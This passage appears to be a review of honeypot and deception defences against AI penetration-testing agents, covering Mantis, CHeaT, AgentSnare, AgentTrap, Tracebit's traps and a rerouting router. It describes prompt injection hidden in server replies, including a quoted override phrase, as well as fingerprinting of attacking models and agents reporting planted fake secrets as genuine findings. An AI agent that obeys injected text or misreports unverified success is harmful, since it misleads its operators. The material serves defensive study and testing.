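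Some text falls between false evidence and injected instructions. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) hid the words "SQL Injection detected" in the banner of a decoy web server. (SQL injection is a common flaw that lets outsiders send commands to a website's database.) They doubt that this counts as prompt injection, because the words point to a flaw without telling the agent to do anything. The statement was also true, since they had deliberately given the decoy that flaw.

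The distinction between injected instructions and false evidence matters because models are getting better at refusing the instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist injected instructions. An attacker's agent loses little by ignoring them, because real servers rarely tell a scanner what to do next. False evidence is harder to refuse because fake version numbers, log entries and passwords look the same as real ones, and an agent that ignored them all would have nothing to attack.

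Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, compared false evidence with injected instructions. Their free tool, CHeaT, plants crafted strings in files, banners and web pages. They describe 15 techniques, only one of which needs prompt injection. When they put the strings from the other techniques inside injected instructions, a few worked better, including the claim that a machine had no vulnerabilities. Most worked less well, often because the model or the company hosting it detected the attempt at manipulation.

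Two defenses against false evidence were also tested on PentestGPT, a penetration-testing system running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without a defense, it fell for 84% of the planted strings. When its instructions included a warning that described the techniques, it fell for only 1%, but it also treated 94% of the clean data as traps. With a combination of several detectors, it did better overall, falling for 14% of the planted strings and treating 25% of the clean data as traps.

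Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that ten traps would still catch that last agent 78% of the time, since 1 − 0.858¹⁰ is about 0.78. This assumes that the traps succeed or fail independently. An agent that recognises one fake log entry will probably recognise others like it, so the true figure could be much lower.

### From scan output to the next choice

PentestGPT and several similar agents use one model in three roles. A summariser shortens the output of each tool, a reasoner keeps a written list of findings and tasks, and an executor turns the chosen task into a command. Suppose such an agent scans a network that contains a payroll server at 10.0.4.20 and a honeypot at 10.0.4.31. The honeypot's banner advertises OpenSSL 1.0.1, an encryption library version with the Heartbleed flaw, which lets outsiders read parts of a server's memory.

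1. The executor runs nmap, whose output includes a line for each service and its banner.
2. The summariser condenses the output. It notes that 10.0.4.31 is probably vulnerable to Heartbleed and that 10.0.4.20 has a web server with no obvious flaw.
3. The reasoner adds two tasks to its list: test 10.0.4.31 for Heartbleed, and look for hidden pages on 10.0.4.20.
4. The reasoner picks the next task. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that models favour widely publicised flaws, probably because these appear so often in their training data. The Heartbleed test therefore comes first.
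5. The executor attacks the honeypot, and the reply goes to the summariser. If the reply fits the advertised flaw, the reasoner adds more tasks on the honeypot. If it doesn't, the agent returns to the payroll server.

An injected order is an attempt to bypass the comparison in steps 3 and 4. False evidence has to win it.

The lure can fail at any step. If 60% of lures reach the task list and the agent acts first on half of those, only 30% of attacks start at the honeypot. Studies of these defences often measure just one step.

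The largest test of CHeaT, for example, stops at step 3. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote 249 strings, put each one in 17 places, such as a login banner, a configuration file and a file name, and gave the resulting 4,233 texts to three agents running on four models. The average success rate was between 55% and 68%, depending on the model. For false evidence, a trial counted as a success if the statement reached the agent's written notes, whether or not the agent acted on it. Every trial also began with the agent already reading the text.

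A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring target choice. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues started with a task list containing one obviously valuable item, logging in to a machine with verified credentials, and added irrelevant tasks such as checking fake flaws and nonexistent ports. Once the list had grown to about 60 tasks, PentestGPT picked the valuable one only about 20% of the time.

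Clutter can thus protect a real machine without making any honeypot attractive, but it could also hide the clues meant to draw an attacker to a honeypot. A defender who wants the attacker to choose a particular honeypot should probably plant a few strong clues instead of hundreds of weak ones.

An agent may stay on its chosen path for a long time. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT a file server with many ordinary folders and one called "private_docs", which contained 250 folders nested one inside another. In 20 trials, the agent consistently descended to the last folder. The researchers were measuring wasted time, but the result also suggests that the agent's first choice matters more than it would for a person who samples several options before committing.

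### Early systems and the models they fooled

The first honeypots for language-model agents appeared in late 2024 and relied on prompt injection. One was Reworr and Volkov's LLM Agent Honeypot, whose injected text led attacking agents to reveal that they were language models, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues recount. It detected agents that had already reached it, but did not measure which targets they chose or how much time they wasted.

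*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* describes the other system, Mantis, which adds decoy services to the machine it protects, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page with an obvious database flaw. Pasquini and colleagues chose these decoys because they are common in hacking competitions, and models learn partly from published solutions to those competitions. They compare the decoys to what biologists call a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated signal that an animal prefers to the real thing.

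After an agent exploits a decoy, Mantis puts an instruction in the reply and uses control codes to hide it from a person at a terminal. Text that congratulated the agent on its progress and named a next step looked more like evidence than "ignore all previous instructions" did, and it worked better.

One version attacks the agent's own machine. In another, the instruction leads the agent to a fake file system where every folder contains new folders with names such as "credentials_dump". The agents never turned back, even when a single folder listing had thousands of entries, which would have made a human operator suspicious.

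Pasquini and colleagues report that Mantis was over 95% effective against agents running on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each agent had only one machine to attack, so the experiments tested whether it would choose decoy services over real ones on that machine and then waste time. They did not test which of several hosts an agent would prefer.

The full test of CHeaT also used one machine at a time. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked 11 practice machines three times without the defence and three times with it. For the defended runs, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted ten strings on each machine, chosen from the most effective combinations of technique and location. The agent got in on 19 of the 33 undefended runs and none of the 33 defended ones.

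The paper reports this as a 100% success rate across the 11 machines, but on three of them the agent had found no way in even without the defence. The paper also did not compare the defence with the same amount of harmless text. Since 60 irrelevant tasks were enough to confuse this agent, part of the effect may have come from clutter instead of deception. The test measured whether the agent could find a real weakness among false leads, with no honeypot as an alternative target.

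### Fixed lures against newer models

These results have not held for newer models. *AgentSnare* recreated 13 lures from CHeaT and Mantis and deployed them together against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Each model attacked each of 15 web applications three times. The applications came from CVE-Bench, a collection of real, critical flaws with an automatic check for successful attacks.

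Without any defence, at least one of the three attempts succeeded for 29 of the 60 pairs of model and application. The number was the same with the 13 lures in place. Agents did not act on eight of the lures, and for each of the other five, an agent ran one or two commands before returning to the real target.

The agents' records suggest three reasons:

- Six lures had nothing to do with what the agent was investigating at the time. All the injected instructions were in this group.
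- Five were easy to check. One claimed that the machine had a user called "LLM" with a weak password, in the hope that the agent would spend hours guessing it. The agent looked at the list of users, found no such name and moved on.
- Two came up against stronger evidence, because the agent had already verified a real way in.

AgentSnare is an alternative to fixed lures, so its developers had an interest in showing that fixed lures fail. They also moved the lures into web-page comments and similar places, whereas Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had spread theirs across a whole machine. Still, an exact tie at 29 makes a large effect unlikely. A lure that worked on GPT-4o in 2024 needs to be tested again on current models before a defender relies on it.

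### Decoy hosts built during the attack

AgentSnare tries to remove those weaknesses by building the decoy as the agent explores it. A small program in front of the real application adds hints to its replies where penetration testers routinely look: page headers, comments in the page source, and the file listing pages that search engines should skip. The hints lead to a supposed maintenance login that requires no password. The login opens a simulated computer that runs no real operating system.

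When the agent requests something that does not exist yet, such as a configuration file, a language model writes it. The model's input includes what the agent has done so far, so the file can fit what the agent is investigating. If the file mentions a database server and an account, the system records both as facts. A conventional program checks new material against these records and handles requests for things that already exist, so an agent that checks the account ten commands later gets a consistent answer.

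Honeypots that use language models are an expensive way to handle ordinary internet traffic. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of these honeypots, argues that they are best suited to autonomous agents, because scripted bots are too simple to justify the cost and skilled people can recognize the simulation. AgentSnare keeps its costs down by using a small model with 4 billion parameters, which runs on one graphics card and takes about 0.16 seconds per command.

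The training of that small model resembles the calculation of adversarial examples on a surrogate. A simulated attacker explores a decoy, and at each step a larger model writes three candidate replies. The simulation then samples four possible next actions for each candidate and computes

retention = (next actions that stay in the decoy) / 4

If the candidates score 4/4, 3/4 and 1/4, the first becomes part of the decoy and the simulation continues from it. The small model learned from 24,807 such selections. The simulated attacker ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not among the models in the main test, so the selected replies had to work on other models too.

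The main test compared AgentSnare with Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that gives scripted answers, and HoneyLLMd, which adapts its answers with a language model. All three simulated a computer behind the same maintenance login. The table shows how many of the 15 applications each attacker exploited in at least one of three attempts.

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax M3 | Total (of 60) |
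|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 29 |
| 13 fixed lures | 13 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 29 |
| Cowrie | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, because the other two models rarely succeeded even without a defence. Cowrie, an old honeypot with scripted answers, prevented ten of the 29 successes once the real application pointed to it, while the 13 fixed lures prevented none.

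The agents sent 49.9% of their commands to AgentSnare's decoy. After first entering it, they sent 57.2% of their remaining commands there. They reported completing the task 724 times, and 648 of those reports relied on evidence from the decoy.

This experiment measured both choice and wasted time, and the two are hard to separate. Each agent had a limit of 200 commands, so a decoy that absorbs half of them leaves about 100 for the real application. Some attacks might have succeeded with a larger allowance. Roh and colleagues point out that the real flaw stays reachable throughout, so the application is safe only while the agent prefers the bait. (Their own honeypot instead moves a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application.)

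The agent chose between one application and one decoy host. This is closer to a choice among hosts than anything in the tests of Mantis or CHeaT. But the agent's task named the application from the start, so the experiment does not show which machine the agent would have picked from a scan of a whole network.

It is also unclear how much the specially trained model contributed. In a separate test, a different attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, compromised six of the 15 applications without a defence, three when the simulated computer used the small model without its special training, and none when it used the trained model. A difference of three applications out of 15 could easily be chance, and with training, the decoy absorbed a share of commands only 4 percentage points higher. Consistency mattered as well. With a larger model, GPT-6 Luna, one application was compromised when the model wrote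 for the simulated computer and four when it answered each command without that system's records.

### Decoys beside the real weakness

A defender can also place the decoy inside the application the agent is attacking. *AgentTrap* adds false endpoints that ordinary users never request but an agent's scan will find. An endpoint's first reply reveals little. If the agent keeps probing, a language model uses the agent's earlier requests and the application's actual state to write replies with stronger signs of a flaw.

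The test application had a real endpoint with an SQL injection flaw and a separate false endpoint. An attack counted as successful if the agent used the real flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Eight publicly available agents, including PentAGI and Claude Code, each ran three times with each of two models, giving 48 runs per defence. The test compared AgentTrap with two other deceptive defences. One always returned the same misleading reply, and the other became more enticing after a fixed number of requests.

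The overall success rate fell from 95.8% without a defence to 79.2% with AgentTrap. The table breaks these figures down by the maker of the agent's model.

| Defence | Claude models (18 runs) | DeepSeek models (30 runs) | All (48 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 29 | 46 |
| Same reply every time | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Fixed escalation | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| AgentTrap | 16 | 22 | 38 |

AgentTrap reduced the number of successes from 46 to 38 (p = 0.03, Fisher's exact test). The same test gives p = 0.15 for the difference between AgentTrap and the fixed reply, so the advantage of adapting to the agent is uncertain. Even the p-value of 0.03 is somewhat optimistic, because the test treats repeated runs of the same agent and model as independent.

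The effect was also narrow, with five of the eight prevented successes coming from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In every AgentTrap run with these agents, the system also obtained the agent's own access key, which is a second aim of its false endpoints. These results therefore don't show how well the endpoints would work without obtaining the key.

This experiment measured agents' choices within one application, and for most agents the decoy hardly affected the outcome. An agent that tries both endpoints will eventually find the real flaw. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an even clearer case with a small, 9.7-billion-parameter model. The target exposed a real key at one address and had decoys at others. In one session with fixed decoys and one with adaptive decoys, the model requested none of them and reached its objective in six requests. The session without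 decoys failed because the model kept trying the wrong address.

Three sessions are too few to compare the defences, but they illustrate how an agent can avoid decoys placed beside a real weakness. The researchers' next version replaced the leaked key with bait, so an attacker following the same path would encounter it. AgentSnare's hints have a similar advantage because they arrive with the real application's replies.

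### Making real targets look fake

The lures described so far try to make a decoy attractive. In October 2026, Tracebit, a company that sells decoys and other deception tools, also tried the opposite. Its *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reports tests of nine traps on seven models (Astra, Opus, GLM, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber) in simulated company accounts on Amazon's cloud. Each agent started with limited access and had two hours to reach objectives such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

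One trap was a fake penetration-test report that described real targets as "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm. Some agents treated the report as accurate and stopped early, leaving exploitable targets untouched. With the report as the only trap, fewer runs of GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective. The report is a text version of the two-sided disguise, in which real machines look like honeypots. It changed which targets the agents chose within one cloud account, but an agent that stopped did not necessarily move to a decoy.

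Astra, however, reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. Perhaps it discounted the warning and used the report as a list of places to look. An attacker can still learn from false evidence about a real target that the target exists.

The measure for most of the other traps was wasted time. These traps included encrypted files that took effort to crack, a slow password-recovery service, and a decoy service with practically endless pages. One GLM 5.3 run covered 825 of those pages, which repeated the same six fragments. With all nine traps in place, Astra's runs took almost nine times as long and reached fewer than half as many objectives.

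Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that the traps reduced the success of attacks by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. The 91% figure is a best case, not an average. Tracebit's measure of cost per objective includes the money spent on failed runs, so a lower success rate also raises it. If each run cost three times as much and the runs achieved a third as many objectives, the cost per objective would rise ninefold.

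The experimental design is better than in much of this field. Tracebit describes ten runs for each combination of trap and model, with a control for each model and a fresh environment for each run. Tracebit has a commercial interest in favourable results because it turns traps that do well in these tests into products. However, it also reported the case in which a trap helped Astra, which makes its results more credible.

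### Matching the lure to the attacker's model

If a lure stops one model and helps another, a defender would like to know which model is attacking. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues built honeypot services to find out. One is a fake deployment service that releases credentials only to visitors who submit a written record of the change they want to make. The record can help identify the model because models differ in wording, organisation and the details they include.

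Some of the services also request the name of the visitor's model during what looks like a normal connection procedure. If the answer is plausible, the defender uses it. Otherwise, a classifier represents the agent's writing by the short sequences it contains, subtracts an average profile, and picks the known model with the most similar profile. The classifier needs no injected instruction, so a model's training against prompt injection does not interfere with it.

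The combined method identified the right model out of 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time on two such services. A separate set of tests identified the harness, the software that runs the model's commands, from four candidates in 92% of runs. These tests rely on behavior such as how long the harness waits for a slow reply. When Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

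A simple calculation shows what this could be worth. Suppose that attackers use models X and Y equally often, and that two lures work at these invented rates:

| Lure | Works on model X | Works on model Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake report | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Endless decoy service | 30% | 60% | 45% |

A defender who always uses the same lure succeeds 45% of the time, whichever lure it is. If the defender identifies the model correctly 90% of the time and picks the lure that works better on that model, the success rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% against X and 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% against Y, or 65% on average. The defender could also plant both lures at once, unless one makes the agent suspicious of the other.

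Identifying an intruder's model also solves part of the surrogate problem. A defender who knows that an intruder uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash can test lures on the same model before planting them. This would have been useful in the AgentTrap experiment, where that model accounted for most of the prevented successes. In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues similarly suggested that Mantis could identify the model first and then generate an injected instruction tailored to it, though their own system used general wording.

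However, the defender learns nothing until the agent uses one of the identifying services, and Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues analyse the recorded interactions afterwards. The result would come too late to influence the attacker's first choice of target, though it could help the defender design lures for a later stage or for the same group's next attack.

The writing classifier also always picks one of the models it knows, so it misidentifies newly released models. This can be worse than not identifying the model at all, because a defender who mistook Astra for Kimi might plant the fake report and help the attacker find the real targets sooner.

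## Using contact with a honeypot to detect, block or reroute the attacker

An attacker lured into a honeypot can still reach the real machine, as in the tests of AgentSnare and *AgentTrap*. If it finds nothing useful in the honeypot, it can return to its list of targets and choose another.

In the three-host example, the defender's two changes reduced the server's share of the attacker's choices to 12%. But an attacker that makes ten independent choices still has about a 70% chance of picking the server at least once. If the first contact with the honeypot ends the attack, the attacker can reach the server only by picking it before the honeypot. The chance of that is 12/(12 + 86), or about 12%, however many choices the attacker makes. Without the disguise, the same response would leave the attacker an 88% chance of reaching the server, because it would usually pick the server first.

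### Four responses to contact

| Response | What the defender does | What the attacker notices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notifies a person or another program | Nothing | The attack continues until someone acts |
| Block | Refuses traffic from the attacker's address | Connections fail | The attacker can return from another address |
| Revocation | Cancels the attacker's session, key or password | Requests fail | Other stolen credentials still work |
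| Rerouting | Sends the attacker's traffic to an isolated copy | Ideally nothing | The copy must be convincing and well isolated |

Alerts are the cheapest option. *Hacking the Hackers* (Horizon3, 2026) recommends honeytokens and other tripwires for early detection. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives similar advice, according to *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026). CISA says organisations can set up decoys with security tools they already own, but should tie each tripwire to a clear response procedure.

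Alerts achieve little unless they lead to a response. In the cloud tests in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), even the control accounts contained ordinary canaries, but apparently nobody acted on the alerts, and agents reached an objective in 70 of the 71 control runs. Zeltser argues in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* (2026) that the future of deception depends on how much attention defenders can spare for it, since other problems usually seem more urgent.

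Rerouting takes the most preparation. According to Zorz, CISA treats luring intruders into a controlled environment as a later step because it requires isolated infrastructure, good logging and skilled staff. Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, which reproduces a standard security control, also calls for isolation and adds that some uses may need legal advice first.

### Shadow honeypots and honey-patches

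Researchers developed two forms of rerouting long before language-model agents existed. *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to handle the many mistakes made by anomaly detectors, which flag unusual traffic. The system sends each flagged request to a "shadow", a version of the same program with extra checks for attacks. If the shadow detects an attack, it undoes any changes the request made, and a filter blocks later copies of the attack. If the request is harmless, the visitor gets the normal reply after a slight delay.

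This works because the shadow shares all its data with the real program. A wrongly flagged customer's order still counts when it goes through the shadow, so the defender can make the detectors very sensitive. In tests, sensitive settings produced less than one false alarm per minute on a busy connection, while the shadow version of the Apache web server could process about 1,300 requests per second. The prototype detected only memory errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes beyond the space set aside for its data.

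Honey-patches, which date from 2014, reroute attackers when they try to exploit a patched flaw. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* illustrates the idea with a program that reads entry *i* of a list without checking that the list is long enough. An ordinary patch adds the check and stops the program if *i* is too large. A honey-patch adds the same check, but instead of stopping the program, it moves the attacker's connection to an isolated decoy, where the read goes ahead and the exploit seems to have worked.

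When an ordinary patch blocks an exploit, attackers can see that it failed and move on to another. A honey-patch hides the failure, but the defender has to know about the flaw before writing one.

### How the Gingerbread House defence works

Roh and colleagues reroute language-model attackers without needing to know the flaw in advance. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 plans the deception in two roles. As the analyst, it reads the application's source code, probes a test copy and lists up to ten places an attacker is likely to target. As the designer, it turns that list into decoy pages, fake endpoints, hints, honeytokens and detection rules. Automatic checks reject plans that would change how the real application behaves. Planning took between 7 and 16 minutes per application and typically cost a little over $2.

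During an attack, a conventional program called the router keeps track of each visitor's state:

- **Normal** visitors use the real application.
- **Suspect** visitors have sent something that looks like an attack, or have received five "not found" errors within twenty requests. They still reach the real application.
- **Confirmed** visitors have used a honeytoken, opened a decoy page or fake endpoint, or sent an attack pattern to one of the places on the analyst's list.

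The router sends the confirming request and everything after it to a shadow copy of the application, which has its own network, storage and fake secret. For example, an agent might open a fake backup page, then discover a real database flaw ten minutes later. Its exploit would work only on the copy. Unlike the 2005 shadow, this one shares no data with the real application, and the router never moves a visitor back. The router also delays deceptive replies by two to four seconds.

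Roh and colleagues compared no deception, the static plan just described, and an augmented version of that plan. In the augmented version, a language model adds new lures to the shadow after confirmation. The router also gains rules, including one that confirms any suspect visitor at its 20th request and another that intercepts a reply about to reveal the real secret.

The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each had eight possible goals, such as reading a secret file or running code on the server, and had to find a flaw without being told what it was. In every condition, their instructions included a warning to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

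| Attacker and tasks | No deception | Static plan | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The Opus 4.8 results are the least useful for predicting how well the deception would work in other settings, because Roh and colleagues had developed it against that attacker on those tasks. The 20 new tasks are a fairer test because none of them influenced the design.

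ARTEX's result of zero compromises on the 40 older tasks comes from only 31 valid runs. Two applications failed to start properly, and seven runs broke the rules by using a web tool, though none of those seven compromised the real target. Among tasks that ARTEX had compromised without the defence and then attacked in a valid run with it, the static plan prevented compromise on all 15 older tasks and all 15 new ones. Zero compromises in 30 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%.

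Each attacker also made only one counted attempt per task in each condition, so the results don't show how often a persistent attacker would get through. ARTEX kept a database across tasks, and in 22 of 176 runs it retrieved records from an earlier attack on the same flaw. With the affected tasks excluded, the defense prevented 13 compromises on the older tasks and 11 on the new ones, and no task was compromised only when the defense was on.

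### Grading both copies

A fall in real compromises has at least two possible explanations. The defence might have confused the attacker so badly that it never found a working exploit, or the attacker might have found one and used it on the shadow copy. To tell these apart, the ARTEX experiments ran the same automatic grader on the real application and the shadow copy.

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 10 out of 20 applications without a defence and on none with it. If the attacker also succeeds on none of the shadows, the defence stopped its exploits from working. If it succeeds on 10 shadows, the exploits still work and the defence only redirected them to the shadows.

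ARTEX's results were much closer to the second case. On the 30 older tasks with valid runs in both conditions, its exploits worked on 15 real applications without deception and on 13 shadows with the static plan. On the new tasks, the figures were 15 and 12. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.73 and p = 0.25), but there were too few runs to rule out that the defence made exploitation moderately harder.

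The attacker therefore remained dangerous, and the applications were safe because the router detected it in time and the shadow was isolated. If either had failed, many of these exploits would presumably have worked on the real target. The defender can also study a rerouted exploit as a working attack on a flaw that nobody had told the planner about.

The lures were only partly responsible for recognising the attacker. In the 51 valid runs with the static plan, 28 confirmations of ARTEX came from an attack pattern sent to a place on the analyst's list, and 23 came from a decoy page or fake endpoint. The first kind is ordinary attack detection, guided by a language model's reading of the source code.

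The lures mattered most when the analyst had missed the flaw. The analyst's list named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for the older tasks. The analyst missed the flaw in six of the 15 applications that ARTEX had compromised without deception and then attacked in valid runs with the static plan. ARTEX revealed itself in all six by opening a lure or attacking another place on the list.

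Roh and colleagues did not test a router that refuses requests from confirmed visitors instead of rerouting them. A block triggered at the same moment would probably have protected the real applications just as well, because ARTEX had no way to return as a different visitor. Rerouting should have an advantage when an attacker would respond to a block by changing its address, but the study did not test this either.

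### False secrets in the attacker's report

The shadow and the lures also contained fake secrets, which reveal whether the attacker believed what it found. Roh and colleagues' software extracted one secret-like value from each ARTEX run. Across the 110 valid runs with either version of the deception, that value was a planted fake 55 times:

| What ARTEX did with the fake | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reported it as a genuine finding | 30 |
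| Recorded it but questioned it | 7 |
| Saw it in a tool's output without recording it | 18 |

In 20 of the 30 runs with a false report, ARTEX had no working exploit, so its operator would have received a "success" that came entirely from a lure. An operator who later tried to use a fake credential could set off another alert.

ARTEX sometimes recognised one decoy but still reported others as genuine. In one run, it classified a leaked administrator password as a decoy because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same file as genuine. In five of the 30 false reports, ARTEX labelled some other item as a decoy or trap.

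Opus 4.8 submitted no planted secrets in 80 runs with deception. The comparison with ARTEX is imperfect because Opus wrote its answer to a file, while the software had to pick a value out of ARTEX's output. Even so, an attacker can be moved to a copy without being fooled by the fake evidence there.

The augmented version produced false reports in 17 of 51 paired runs, compared with 10 for the static plan, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Its language model also cost nearly $2 per attack. Because the model starts work only after confirmation, it could hardly have affected whether ARTEX reached the real application.

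### Deception compared with removing the weakness

Roh and colleagues left each application's flaw in place. A defender who knows about a flaw would normally fix it, which raises the question of what deception adds afterwards. *Optional Traps* tests this with a mock service that stores records and releases them to anyone with a valid key. A debugging page on the service leaks such a key. The researchers compared three versions:

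| Version | What the debugging page returns | Successful thefts | Attackers whose access was revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened and deceptive | A fake key that triggers revocation | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle row shows that removing the leaked key was enough to reduce thefts from 20 to 0. Without the hardened version for comparison, the drop would have seemed to be due to deception. The fake key added detection, identifying the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions and cutting off its access for 15 minutes. In the remaining session, the attacker read the bait but tried a different, invalid key.

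This comparison could not show that a trap prevents further thefts, because there were already none once the leaked key was gone. The key was the only deliberate weakness, so the attacker had nothing left to exploit. A harder test would have included a second weakness unknown to the defender, because revocation might then have stopped the attacker before it found that weakness. The attacker was also a small model with 4 billion parameters, and its instructions named the pages to explore.

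*Optional Traps* separates deception from repair but leaves nothing for deception to prevent. The Gingerbread House study leaves a real flaw in place but doesn't compare rerouting with a simple block. An experiment could measure deflection and prevention separately by keeping an undisclosed flaw in every condition, using the same detection rules to trigger either a block or rerouting, and grading both copies.

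### Revoking access after an alert

Another test in *Optional Traps* measured how quickly an alert can cut off an attacker. It used OpenCanary, a free honeypot program, on a machine in Google's cloud. The researchers gave a scripted attacker a valid key on purpose, so that only detection could stop it:

1. The attacker logged in to the honeypot.
2. OpenCanary sent an alert to a small program that checked where the alert came from, removed the password and added a digital signature.
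3. The gateway in front of the records checked the signature and revoked the attacker's access.
4. The attacker tried to export the records with its valid key, and the gateway refused.

The whole sequence took at most 303 milliseconds. A legitimate client using the same service completed all 100 of its requests after the revocation. The gateway also rejected alerts that were forged, repeated or more than 30 seconds old. Without these checks, an attacker could send false alerts to lock out real users.

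The 303-millisecond figure comes from a single run, although an earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds. It also excludes the time an attacker needs to find the honeypot, which may be far longer. In a separate test with several language-model agents, three lost access the first time they used a fake key, between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving it.

### Contact that comes too late

A fast response helps only if contact comes before the damage. In 951 attack runs, Tracebit found that AI agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator privileges. Canaries gave a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of runs, and the median warning came 8 minutes before the first critical action. SecurityBrief UK quotes Tracebit as calling those eight minutes "an uncomfortably short window" in which to notice, understand and contain an attack. Automatic revocation would easily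 fit into that window, but a person who has to read the alert and check whether it is genuine might miss it.

Tracebit's later tests suggest the window can be even shorter. In 41 of the 71 control runs, agents reached at least one objective within five minutes.

In the Gingerbread House tests, the router confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after a median of 27 seconds on the older tasks and 20 seconds on the new ones. Until then, ARTEX was using the real application. In two of the 31 valid runs on the older tasks with the static plan, it sent attack patterns to that application, though none succeeded. In another run, it sent more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent page before opening a decoy after 133 seconds. Opus 4.8 got through on five tasks, and on one of them it received the real secret before the router confirmed it as an attacker.

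These attackers had to search for a flaw, which gave them many chances to touch a lure. An attacker that already has a working exploit has less need to explore. For the easy tasks among the 20 new ones, the reference exploits needed only two or three requests, while the router took a median of five to confirm ARTEX across the whole set. The router might still catch the exploit itself if the analyst had listed the vulnerable page. Otherwise, the attacker could finish before touching a lure.

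### Attackers that change address

A router has to identify which requests come from the same visitor. This wasn't necessary in the Gingerbread House experiments because all of the attacker's traffic arrived through its own dedicated entrance. A real router would have to rely on a network address or login session. An attacker that changed either would be treated as a normal visitor again, and could send another handful of requests to the real application before the router confirmed it as an attacker.

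Real attackers change addresses. Securitricks' *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026) summarises an attack on an Amazon cloud account in which the intruder rotated addresses and moved between 19 identities. Blocking one address or revoking one identity would have left the intruder with others.

The same limitation affects attacks by teams of agents. In the multi-agent test in *Optional Traps*, each agent had its own signed identity, so revoking one did not affect the rest. This protects legitimate users but leaves the attacker's other agents connected. Two of the five attacking agents kept their access. They stole nothing, but all of the team's export requests went to a nonexistent page, so the result is weak evidence that revocation would have stopped them.

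A defender could respond more broadly, for example by replacing every key that the detected agent might have seen. The defender could also give each visitor a different fake key, a type of honeytoken. If someone later uses that key from a new address, the defender can link that address to the original visitor. The defender can make this link only after the attacker uses the key, which an attacker that suspects a trap may never do.

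### Legitimate users flagged by mistake

The case for acting automatically depends on legitimate users never touching a decoy. Roh and colleagues checked this with a harmless program that followed links through each application. In 117 runs, the router never confirmed the program as an attacker and marked it as suspect only twice, both times because one application's broken links caused a burst of errors.

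This result is encouraging but limited. Even if the 117 runs were independent, they would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, which on a site with 10,000 visitors a day would mean sending 300 people to a fake application. The program also never logged in, searched or uploaded a file, which are the actions most likely to resemble an attack. A customer sent to the shadow might place an order that never reaches the real system. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to release such users.

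Blocking a network address can affect many people at once. An office or university may send all its traffic through one shared address, so a single infected computer could cause everyone there to lose access.

A newer problem is that legitimate AI agents can also trigger decoys. In one test in *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead and lost its access. In a later test with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and did not use it. As more organisations let AI agents use their systems, contact with a decoy will become weaker evidence of an intruder. *Optional Traps* therefore recommends limited, reversible responses, such as its 15-minute revocation of access.

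## Attackers that test whether a target is a honeypot

A defender can block or reroute an attacker only after the attacker touches a honeypot or a lure. An attacker can avoid that contact or cut it short by fingerprinting honeypots, which means telling them from real machines by how they reply and behave. It can also rank a target lower if it suspects a honeypot, so a honeypot then has to look genuine as well as attractive.

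### What gives honeypots away

Most clues are side effects of how people build and run honeypots, and real machines can show the same ones:

| Clue | Why honeypots show it | Why a real machine might show it too |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete protocol | The developers wrote only the replies that most visitors trigger | The software is old, rare or modified |
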